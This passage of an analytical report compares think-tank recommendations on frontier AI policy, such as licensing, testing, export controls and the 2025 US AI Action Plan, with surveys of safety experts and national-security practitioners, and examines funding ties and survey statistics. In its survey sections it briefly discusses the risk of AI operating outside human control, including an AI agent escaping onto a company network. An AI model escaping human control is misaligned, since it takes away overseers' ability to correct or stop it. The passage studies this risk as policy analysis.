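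Gladstone is an outlier among published reports in recommending licensing, but the other reports may understate support for it among people at the think tanks that published them. According to Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing to a House committee and in the Washington Post. His colleague Jeff Alstott drafted a detailed licensing proposal, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. Paul Scharre of CNAS also supported licensing. This was in 2023, when senators of both parties were drafting a licensing framework. RAND stressed that Alstott's draft was not final, and CNAS takes no institutional positions.

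### The AI Action Plan

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the plan's full text. The plan opens by attacking regulation. It praises President Trump for rescinding Biden's executive order on AI and calls for agencies to repeal rules that slow AI down. Agencies would also consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funds, and could limit funding where those laws might make it less effective. This approach conflicts with most of what safety experts want, though the plan contains some notable exceptions.

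The most important exception is testing. The plan gives the lead to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department. CAISI would work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The rationale is that American models are the most advanced, so testing them shows what dangerous capabilities adversaries will soon have. CAISI would also examine foreign models for backdoors, and agencies would recruit leading researchers to do the work. According to the Atlantic Council, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models by June 2026.

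CAISI depends on AI companies' cooperation. The Action Plan gives it no power to demand a model or delay a release, and there is no rule for what happens after a bad test result. A safety expert would probably support the testing but object to these omissions.

The gap matters most for open-weight models, which the plan also promotes. It says start-ups can adapt open models without depending on one supplier, companies and agencies with sensitive data can run them privately, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. It argues that open models could become worldwide standards, so the United States should make sure the leading ones are American. To support open models, it proposes better access to computing power for academics and start-ups, partly through financial markets where they could buy computing time much as traders buy commodities. It leaves the decision to publish a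 model's weights "fundamentally up to the developer".

If CAISI found that an unreleased open-weight model gave real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, the plan would still let the company release the model. Most companies would hold back in a case that clear. But test results are often ambiguous, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has an incentive to read them favourably.

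The plan is firmer on export controls. It proposes using location features on chips to check that they haven't reached countries of concern, involving intelligence agencies in enforcement, and extending controls to the components of chipmaking machines. The United States could also impose tariffs on allies that supply what it withholds. The plan recommends that defence and intelligence agencies help AI companies protect their work from hackers and insiders. It also calls for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, but only for military and intelligence use.

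The plan justifies safety research mainly by its military usefulness. It says developers often can't explain why a model produced a given output, which makes AI hard to rely on where lives are at stake. It therefore proposes a programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. A safety expert would fund much of the same work to prevent loss of control, which the plan doesn't include in its list of risks to evaluate.

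Its strictest safety rule applies to institutions that receive federal research money, not to AI developers. These institutions would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the requirement would be enforced rather than left to voluntary promises.

CSET pointed out that the plan proposed only what federal agencies could do and left out immigration, which many respondents thought essential to America's supply of AI talent. On the day the plan was published, the president signed three executive orders to carry out parts of it, covering permits for data centres, exports of American AI technology and alleged political bias in models that the government buys. None dealt with evaluating dangerous abilities or protecting AI companies from theft. In 2026, a year after the plan proposed a centre for sharing information on AI security threats, the Atlantic Council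 was still recommending that the government establish and fund it.

### Shared money and shared people

When security writers and safety experts recommend the same measure, their agreement is stronger evidence for it if they reached their conclusions independently. Suppose an adviser is twice as likely to recommend a good measure as a bad one. Two independent recommendations then quadruple the odds that the measure is good, but if the second adviser is only repeating the first, the odds just double.

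The two groups share a major funder, Open Philanthropy, which is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. Politico reported that it gave CSET $55 million before the centre's launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, almost all of the centre's funding. In the spring of 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a further $10.5 million that October, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records another $2.5 million in May 2025. Matheny could spend both of these later gifts at his discretion.

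RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, discloses that its supporters include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings.

Both CNAS reports in the table have a similar background. CNAS's project page *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, which features *Superpowers and AGI*, credits Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). The 2024 primer seems to come from the same project under an earlier name, since CNAS's event announcement *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security* attributes it to an "AI Safety and Stability" project. The Future of Life Institute has also worked directly with security organisations. It supported the Institute for Security and Technology's survey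 and held the meetings behind *Converging Risks*, a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and global security.

People also move between the groups. Before he took over RAND, Matheny was CSET's founding director, one of the 15 members of the 2021 Commission and a White House technology official. In 2023 he joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. The Horizon Institute, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped start in 2022, pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND and CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found that the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited some.

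The table allows a rough test of whether these funding ties affected the advice. The three reports from RAND and CNAS recommend fewer of the nine measures than the Action Plan or the Atlantic Council does, and none of the three proposes licensing or a pause. If the funding had influenced them, their recommendations should have been the closest to a safety expert's list.

The ties show up more clearly in the choice of problems. Loss of control is one of Mitre's five problems, an issue in the 2024 primer and, according to *Superpowers and AGI*, one of five ways AGI would affect the balance of power. It is absent from the Commission's summary, the Action Plan's list of risks and the Atlantic Council's main findings. In support of his account, Mitre cites testimony by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about the danger. Funding might explain this pattern, but so might the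 subject matter, because a paper on AGI is more likely to discuss loss of control than a paper on procurement. Funders also look for researchers who already share their concerns. Six documents are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Agreement on export controls looks more independent. The Commission recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, when hardly anyone in Washington was discussing frontier models, and an administration hostile to AI regulation recommended stricter enforcement in 2025. Matheny sat on the Commission, but he was one of 15 members, and the others had many reasons of their own to worry about China.

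### The criticism and the replies

Most of the critics Politico interviewed thought the network was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply, including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial links to Moskovitz. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws in which their funders had a stake.

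Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that many of its grantees don't share its concerns about catastrophic risk, and that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies more than small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. The same article reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing, which is evidence against the theory that licensing was meant to help the company. RAND and CSET both said that donors don't decide their conclusions.

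The Horizon Institute's defence is weaker on how it selects applicants. Its director said it doesn't screen them for belief in long-term AI risks, but Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview.

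Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, compared the network to the one built in Washington by Eric Schmidt, who chaired the 2021 Commission. The AI industry has also contributed money and staff to the security reports, and its influence can push recommendations in the opposite direction. The Atlantic Council's commissioners included executives from Nvidia and AMD, which sell the chips that export controls restrict, and the commission wanted those controls to protect the commercial viability of American companies. These industry ties don't make the commission's advice wrong, just as Open Philanthropy's grants don't make RAND's advice wrong.

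The defenders are right that an argument doesn't become weaker because of who paid for it. Anyone can check the reasoning that a stolen model lets a rival skip the cost of training. It's harder to check how likely people are to lose control of an AI system that nobody has built yet, so readers have to rely more on experts' judgement. It therefore matters more whether those experts reached the same view separately or learned it from one another.

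## What surveys of AI safety and governance experts put first

In each of the main surveys, safety experts ranked testing models for dangerous abilities before release at or near the top. They rated incident reporting about as highly in the surveys that covered it. Security for model weights scored well with some groups and unevenly with others. None of these surveys covered chip export controls, which national-security advisers often recommend, so they don't show where safety experts would rank those controls.

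### What leading experts agreed on in 2023

Schuett and colleagues ran their survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. They took their 50 statements from what AI companies already did or planned to do, from published proposals and from conversations with other experts. The response rate was 55 percent, which is high for a survey of AI experts. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement.

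Ninety-eight percent agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before release, test it for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict unsafe uses and carry out red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The table gives average scores, on the scale from −2 to 2, for these practices and for the statements closest to the nine measures.

| Subject | Statements and average scores |
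|---|---|
| Testing | Risk assessment before release 1.9; dangerous-capability tests 1.9; outside audits 1.8; red teaming 1.8 |
| Limits on use | Safety restrictions on how people use a model 1.8 |
| Incidents | Reporting safety incidents 1.7 |
| Security | Plan for responding to security incidents 1.7; protection against espionage 1.6; security standards 1.5; sharing security information 1.5; military-grade security 1.4; two people to approve critical decisions 1.4; tracking model weights 1.3 |
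| Pausing | Pausing if tests find dangerous capabilities 1.6 |
| Open weights | No unsafe open release 1.3 |
| Telling governments | Registering large training runs 1.1; notifying a state body before release 0.9 |

The statement that companies should notify one another before releasing a powerful model had the least support (0.4). The next lowest were the statements on avoiding jumps in capability (0.6), letting other AI companies scrutinise a model (0.7), notifying affected parties (0.9) and notifying a state body (0.9).

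Respondents disagreed about open weights more than the score suggests. Almost 14 percent rejected the statement against unsafe open release, about three times the average for the 50 statements, even though the word "unsafe" made it easy to accept. Support for slowing down depended on the reason. Respondents supported a pause once tests had found something dangerous, but 16 percent, the most for any statement, disagreed that companies should avoid releasing models far more capable than existing ones.

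Company employees rated pausing 1.4, against 1.9 from everyone else, and notifying a state body 0.5, against 1.5 from academics. Neither gap is statistically significant, though both would matter because the employees would have to follow the rules. The one significant difference between sectors that Schuett and colleagues reported is that company employees agreed more with the statements overall (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people from nonprofits and think tanks (1.36). That result is less secure than it looks, because the test must have treated each rating as if it came from a different person, so one respondent who tended to agree could count up to 50 times. The test counts pairs made up of one answer from each group, and 25 employees and 13 academics make only 325 pairs of people, but the published statistic is 325,295.

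### Why agreement is not a ranking

Suppose ten experts rate two measures, outside audits and a pause in development. All ten strongly agree with audits. Seven strongly agree with a pause, and the other three somewhat agree. If "strongly agree" counts as 2 and "somewhat agree" as 1, audits average 2.0 and a pause averages 1.7. But the seven may think a pause matters far more than anything else and would choose it if they could have only one measure. A government that followed the scores would then start with audits, against the preference of seven of the ten experts.

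The averages are misleading because the scale stops at "strongly agree", so it can't show how much the seven care about a pause. The same problem could easily have affected the 2023 survey, in which more than half of respondents strongly agreed with 28 of the 50 practices.

Small differences between the scores may also be due to chance. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, which is plausible for a scale like this, the average of 51 answers would have a margin of error of about ±0.2. The gap between outside audits (1.8) and notifying a state body (0.9) is much larger than that, but the gap between protection against espionage (1.6) and security standards (1.5) is too small to show that experts prefer the former.

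### Choosing ten measures out of 27

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and his colleagues thought the 2023 survey was too general and couldn't show why experts answered as they did. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, they approached 303 people in August 2024. Seventy-six completed their survey, and 29 started but didn't finish. About 38 percent of the respondents specialised in AI safety, and only six worked in industry.

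Respondents said how strongly they agreed that each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together. Uuk and colleagues chose eight priorities from the two sets of answers.

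| Measure | Share agreeing that it would be effective, lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing methods | 63–83% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Company governance focused on risk, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
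| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt when crossed | 51–78% |
| Filtering of dangerous requests and outputs | 51–84% |

Experts valued incident reporting partly because it had worked in aviation, and several wanted it to cover near misses. When respondents had to choose ten of 27 measures, they chose outside audits most often, with almost two-thirds including them. Every measure in the table appeared in more than 40 percent of the lists, but choosing at random would have put any given measure in 37 percent of them. The survey therefore shows strong support for outside audits, but the 40 percent cut-off does little to separate the weaker priorities in the table from the measures left out.

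Advanced information security, which includes protecting model weights, got mixed ratings and isn't among the eight measures. The choice of risks probably kept it off the list, since a measure needed support across all four risks to be included. Stealing a model's weights could help someone build a weapon, but it has little to do with whether the model discriminates against job applicants. A survey limited to catastrophic risk might have placed it higher.

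The seventh measure in the table is closer to licensing than anything in the 2023 survey. A standards body or regulator would set a limit on risk or capability, and the company would have to halt development and release if a model crossed it. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well implemented and overseen by a competent regulator. Under those assumptions, the limit would give an outside body much of the power that a licence would. For each risk, at least half of the respondents thought the measure would be effective. The survey ignored costs and asked only whether a measure would work, so their answers were not recommendations that governments adopt it.

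The assumptions also made audits look better than they might be in practice. At an earlier workshop in California, where 15 people rated a longer list, one participant wrote that audits were powerful only if someone had defined acceptable risk and models that failed were kept off the market. The US AI Action Plan provides for evaluations without either condition. Respondents who supported audits in this survey were therefore supporting a stronger policy than the American one.

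### Research areas and a budget of $10 million

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked which technical research would reduce severe harm the most for a given amount of money. They wrote to 515 researchers, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey divided the field into 105 areas, and respondents rated only the ones they knew well, from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability. A high score for importance meant that solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. A high score for tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

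O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score they called "promise". Six of the ten most promising areas were about evaluating dangerous capabilities. Research on predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first. Several kinds of security work scored just as high for importance but ranked much lower for promise because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

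| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| Tests for CBRN capabilities | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| Tests for cyberattack capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |

The budget can change which measure ranks first. Suppose, as an invented example, that experts give weight security 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, and give testing 4 for both. Multiplying the two scores puts testing first, by 16 to 10, although the experts consider weight security more important. If the budget were $1 billion, they might raise the tractability of weight security to 4 and leave testing where it was, because more money wouldn't speed up the tests. Weight security would then rank first, by 20 to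 16, with the importance scores unchanged.

A charity with $10 million should therefore probably fund tests. A government can spend far more, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger two-to-five-year programmes on supply-chain security and on computing systems that protect data while it is in use. The low promise score for weight security is a weak reason for a government to neglect it.

The exact order could easily change. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it 4 instead of 5, it would have dropped to third. The published top 15 also includes two areas with tractability below 4, although O'Brien and colleagues say they required at least 4 for both importance and tractability. If the scales ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the research area in fourteenth place, evaluation methods, would overtake the one in twelfth, on how language models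 reason. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, and the general preference for testing would remain after all of these changes.

The survey excludes policy by design, so it doesn't compare testing research with laws. A respondent could think that tests for cyberattack capabilities deserve more money and still oppose a law requiring companies to run them.

### Which risks experts think are worst

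*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, conducted in late 2025 with 272 experts from many countries. It was a Delphi study, in which experts see the group's answers after each round and may revise their own. Over three rounds, the panel estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would cause in the next five years, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

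If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the panel expected the worst harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities and from competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. Both scored 3.49. The other three risks in the top five were weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and competitive dynamics 16.6 percent. It gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of 10 percent or more.

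These probabilities are very high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by the end of 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. The actual risks overlap a great deal, which lowers the total. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths, since a very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and they describe the figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. The comparison between risks is therefore more useful than the probabilities themselves.

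The panel also considered a future in which people take practical steps to reduce the risks, and still gave five of them more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Competitive dynamics dropped out of this group, so the experts apparently thought practical measures could reduce racing a fair amount. They placed most of the responsibility for reducing the risks on governance bodies, including governments and regulators, and on the developers of general-purpose AI.

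A ranking of risks doesn't translate directly into a ranking of policies. Someone who puts weapons and cyberattacks near the top might want export controls, a ban on open weights or better screening of DNA orders. The best policy also depends on what each one costs and how much of the risk it would remove, so a cheap measure against a moderate risk can do more good than an expensive one against the worst risk.

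### Surveys closer to government policy

Few surveys have asked experts to compare government measures. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) came closest, with a RAND panel of 24 American specialists in technology and policy. In late 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 229 people how they would feel about funding 53 goals for its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, and 107 replied. However, the survey predates ChatGPT, and Rethink Priorities shares its summary only on request.

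*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) studied European policy through a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi survey designed to bring out disagreements instead of settling them. Of the 203 people invited in 2024, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. These were 29 individuals in all, including officials from the European Commission and Parliament. The first round asked respondents to rank issues by importance. Some found this difficult because they considered many of the options equally important, and the researchers dropped ranking questions from the second round. The close scores in other surveys may therefore partly reflect experts' views, as well as the limits of the scale.

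The European panel agreed most clearly that the lasting success of AI regulation would depend more on how well authorities implemented and enforced it than on its scope or technical details. Uuk and colleagues had told their respondents to assume competent enforcement, which removed the hardest part of the problem if the European panel is right. The panel was also more worried about harm in the near and medium term than about human extinction. When asked about threats to democratic societies, 55 percent of respondents picked concentration of power and 46 percent picked disinformation. The panelists are a useful sample of people who work on AI policy in Europe, but most wouldn't count as safety experts in the narrower sense.

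The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covered 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25 percent. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 percent. Respondents wanted more political work, but the question didn't cover which policies that work should promote. One respondent wanted a slowdown or pause to be a separate category.

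Another respondent's comment shows why a low score can be misleading. This person wanted the safety community to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism, because national-security agencies were likely to deal with it, and more on the risk of an authoritarian state, which those same agencies might help to create. Experts asked where additional money should go have reason to give lower scores to problems that others are already working on. Safety experts could therefore give a measure a low score because the national-security community supports it.

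### Who answered the surveys

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum criticised the survey of summit attendees as soon as it was posted there. One said the organisers had invited people with similar views, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle and presented the results as the opinion of safety leaders in general. This commenter thought the guests represented "maybe ~30% of thinking about x-risk and AI safety". The person who ran the survey accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were prominent and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far off are less likely to go into AI safety, so a survey of the field's leaders will make short timelines look more widely accepted than they are.

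The 2023 survey is open to similar criticism. Schuett and colleagues wrote that their list of experts was probably biased towards people they knew, and that those willing to answer might differ from those who weren't. They suggested including specialists from aviation and nuclear power next time. Their questions were also limited. They covered 50 practices, and respondents proposed another 50 when asked what was missing, though hardly any two people suggested the same one.

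The surveys aren't independent either. Noemi Dreksler worked on both the 2023 and the 2024 survey. Lennart Heim co-wrote the first and answered the second. Joe O'Brien and Atte Ojanen answered the 2024 survey and also led studies of their own. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the practitioner survey, is a co-author of the 2026 Delphi study, many of whose authors were also on its panel. The questions overlap as well, since Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 survey as a source for 15 of their 27 measures. Both surveys found strong support for outside audits, but the later result partly reflects the same community answering the same question again.

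### The order among the nine measures

The surveys used different questions, so any combined ranking involves judgement. The ranking below gives most weight to results that appeared in more than one survey and to questions that required respondents to choose between options.

| Place | Measure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pre-release testing | Top scores in 2023; in almost two-thirds of the lists of ten in 2024; six of the ten most promising research areas in 2025 |
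| 2 | Incident reporting | 1.7 in 2023; the highest agreement of any measure in 2024 |
| 3= | Weight security | 1.3 to 1.7 for related practices in 2023; mixed ratings in 2024; high importance but low tractability in 2025 |
| 3= | Caps or pauses | 1.6 for a pause after a dangerous test result; 51–78% thought that limits triggering a halt would work; little support for avoiding jumps in capability |
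| 5 | Limits on open weights | 1.3 in 2023, with unusually high disagreement |
| Unclear | Licensing | No direct question; low scores for registering training runs and notifying governments, but majority support for outside limits that trigger a halt |
| Silent | Chip export controls | No question |
| Silent | International agreements | No question about any particular agreement, though summit attendees wanted more work on relations between China and the United States |
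| Silent | Public funding of safety research | The 2025 survey compared research areas with each other, not with other uses of public money |

The top two rankings are fairly robust, but the tie for third is much less so. Security for model weights would probably rank higher in a survey restricted to weapons and cyberattacks, while a pause might rank higher in one restricted to loss of control. The ranking for pauses covers only those that follow a dangerous finding, so it does not support a fixed ceiling on compute or the halt that Barnett and Scher want.

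Whistleblower protection isn't one of the nine measures, but it was rated higher than several of them. Between 66 and 75 percent of the 2024 respondents thought it would reduce each kind of risk, and some valued it because employees may notice dangers that their company has a reason to overlook.

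## What surveys of national-security practitioners and mixed panels found

National-security practitioners who answered a confidential survey in 2026 worried more about losing control of AI than most of their field's published reports suggest. They rated testing the most effective protection against catastrophe and were almost evenly split on whether to favour speed or safety. A smaller RAND panel of technology and policy experts preferred voluntary measures to mandatory ones, at least partly because they doubted the federal government would adopt anything stricter.

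### Who answered the practitioner survey

The Future of Life Institute funded the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of 111 practitioners. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions and employs two of the survey's four authors, helped with it. Eighty-seven percent of respondents had served in government, for a median of ten years, and 47 percent of those had worked at the Pentagon. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked more than 70 questions, which took 30 to 50 minutes to answer, and offered each respondent $150. Sixteen people answered in an interview instead of online.

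Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch that her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach in the past (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The data is rare, which is a good reason to take it seriously, but the respondents aren't typical of people who work in national security. More than half gave technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, and 85 percent dealt with the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs. An officer who commands a ship or buys aircraft might answer quite differently.

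### Threats and loss of control

Seventy-two percent of respondents put misuse of AI by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, among their top three threats. Automated disinformation came next with 51 percent, followed by security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI, with 39 percent each.

Respondents' median date for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain was 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. The median date for AI well beyond human level was 2038, though 20 respondents thought such AI would never exist.

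Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked respondents how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters towards both ends. Thirty-nine percent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, and 39 percent were sceptical.

The 33 percent is a median probability estimate, so the median respondent thought AI would probably not operate outside human control within ten years. Some public accounts have misreported this. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), presented the figure as the share of respondents who expected people to lose control. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

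The estimates for mass death were much lower. Twenty-six percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and 40 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. The safety leaders surveyed at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave a median estimate of 25 percent for extinction or a permanent loss of human power before 2100. The two questions cover different events and periods, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain fully.

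The practitioners' own answers are also hard to reconcile. Someone who puts the chance of losing control by 2036 at 33 percent and the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 below 5 percent must think that at most about 15 percent of losses of control would kill 10 million people. That view is coherent if most of them would be limited in scale. But some respondents may have been thinking of a single AI agent that escapes onto a company's network. The press release describes a scenario in which people have no way to regain control, which would exclude a brief escape, though respondents may not have read the question so strictly.

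For each milestone, the survey asked respondents for the dates by which they thought it had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. Nineteen people, about one in six, gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 90 percent date earlier than their 50 percent date. The probabilities are therefore best read as rough expressions of concern.

### How the 61 percent was calculated

The most widely quoted result is that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Respondents estimated the risk of a catastrophe before 2050 and gave the highest risk they would tolerate for the sake of what a country gains by leading in AI. They chose a range for each, such as 1 to 5 percent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then checked whether each person's estimated range was higher than, lower than or the same as their acceptable one.

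Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. Nearly a quarter of those who answered the question about acceptable risk said they were too uncertain to set a limit.

| Estimated risk compared with acceptable risk | Share of the 56 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Higher range | 45% | 25 |
| Same range | 16% | 9 |
| Lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61 percent is the sum of the top two rows. It is about 34 people, or 31 percent of everyone who took the survey. It is a majority only because it includes the nine people who chose the same range for the risk and the limit. One of them might have thought the risk was 2 percent and the limit 4 percent, and so found the risk acceptable.

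Whether those nine belong in the total depends on the exact wording of the question. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the limit both as the most risk society should accept and as the level at which pursuing AI leadership would become unacceptable. Under the second description, a person who chose the same range twice thought the risk was too high. They also write that most respondents believe current risk exceeds their threshold, but the 45 percent figure doesn't support that.

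Respondents who left out one of the answers could shift the result in either direction. Some may have declined to name an acceptable risk of mass death because they thought no level was acceptable, others because they thought nobody could estimate the risk. The safest reading is that a substantial minority of experienced practitioners think the country is taking more risk than it should.

### What the practitioners wanted governments to do

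Respondents rated how well six kinds of measure would reduce catastrophic risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated testing and evaluation highest and international coordination lowest.

The report gives two sets of percentages for these ratings. In its summary box, 79 percent rated testing 4 or 5, and 74 percent rated technical safeguards 4 or 5. In the detailed findings, the figures are 74 and 69 percent. The report doesn't explain the difference. Leaving "unsure" answers out of the summary could account for it if 6 or 7 percent of respondents were unsure about each measure. Testing is ahead of technical safeguards in both sets. The summary puts operational governance at 71 percent and international coordination at 44 percent.

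Respondents' written comments help explain why testing came first. Many said the government had no independent way to check what AI companies claim about their products, and some feared companies would use that ignorance to shape policy in their own interest. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive made this point its headline in *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say* (2026). However, respondents could rate every measure highly, as in the surveys of safety experts.

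Other questions did require a choice.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Speed or safety in AI development | 38% balanced; 32% towards safety (12% strongly); 29% towards speed (2% strongly) |
| Arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons | 61% in favour; 10% against; 17% uncertain; most of the rest gave conditional support |
| Kind of AI to prioritise | 28% general-purpose with low autonomy; 28% narrow with high autonomy; 22% narrow with low autonomy; 10% general-purpose with high autonomy |

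The report describes the first result as slightly skewed towards caution. The two sides differ by three percentage points, or about three people, so "evenly divided" would be just as accurate. Six times as many people strongly prioritised safety as strongly prioritised speed, which is stronger evidence of caution.

The answer on autonomy is more striking, because only 10 percent of respondents wanted to prioritise the kind of system that AI companies are building. This isn't evidence that the other 90 percent would ban such systems, since a respondent might just want the government to spend its money on specialised tools for finding software flaws or translating intercepted messages.

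Support for arms control can be compatible with the low rating for international coordination, because people can want an agreement and still doubt that it would work. Some respondents who chose "other" raised the difficulty of enforcing one. The questions also differ in scope. The arms-control question covered weapons systems, so a respondent who wants a treaty on autonomous drones may see no point in one that limits the training of frontier models.

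Another result on international affairs looks unreliable. More than a third of respondents rated their concern about the lack of international norms for military AI at 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, but nobody gave a 5 to any other diplomatic risk listed. More than 100 people would be very unlikely to answer that way by chance. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues present the result as a finding, but a fault in the form or in the coding of the answers seems more likely.

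Respondents agreed most on nuclear weapons. Ninety-six percent said only humans should decide to use them, and 89 percent said AI shouldn't autonomously control the systems that command them. Fewer supported limits that would affect more ordinary military work, with 67 percent backing a ban on autonomous cyber operations and 56 percent backing a ban on lethal force without human authorisation.

### The 93 percent who wanted a standard

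The 42 respondents who answered the optional cybersecurity questions came closest to endorsing regulation. Ninety-three percent of them favoured some kind of standard for AI's cyber risks, but they disagreed about its form. Thirty-six percent (about 15 people) preferred federal minimum rules combined with rules for each sector, 31 percent (about 13) preferred sector rules alone, and 26 percent (about 11) wanted mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

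The press release described the 93 percent as favouring "mandatory regulations", and the institute added that a strong anonymous consensus for mandatory regulation had not become a public one. Only the 11 people who chose cross-sector requirements clearly picked a mandatory option. Federal minimum rules would probably be mandatory too, but sector standards could be voluntary, as many in cybersecurity already are. The question covered only cyber risk, so the answers can't show how many of the 111 would want a law on frontier models.

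The published results do not cover licensing of AI developers, limits on open weights or chip export controls. Weight security comes up only in written comments, where some respondents warned that poor basic cybersecurity would let thieves steal model weights and could lead to loss of control. The survey therefore provides little evidence on several of the measures that security writers and safety experts disagree about most.

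### RAND's panel on desirability and feasibility

Romanosky and colleagues asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy to judge 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three online rounds in January and February 2025. The panel looked for measures that would give people an incentive to make a catastrophe less likely.

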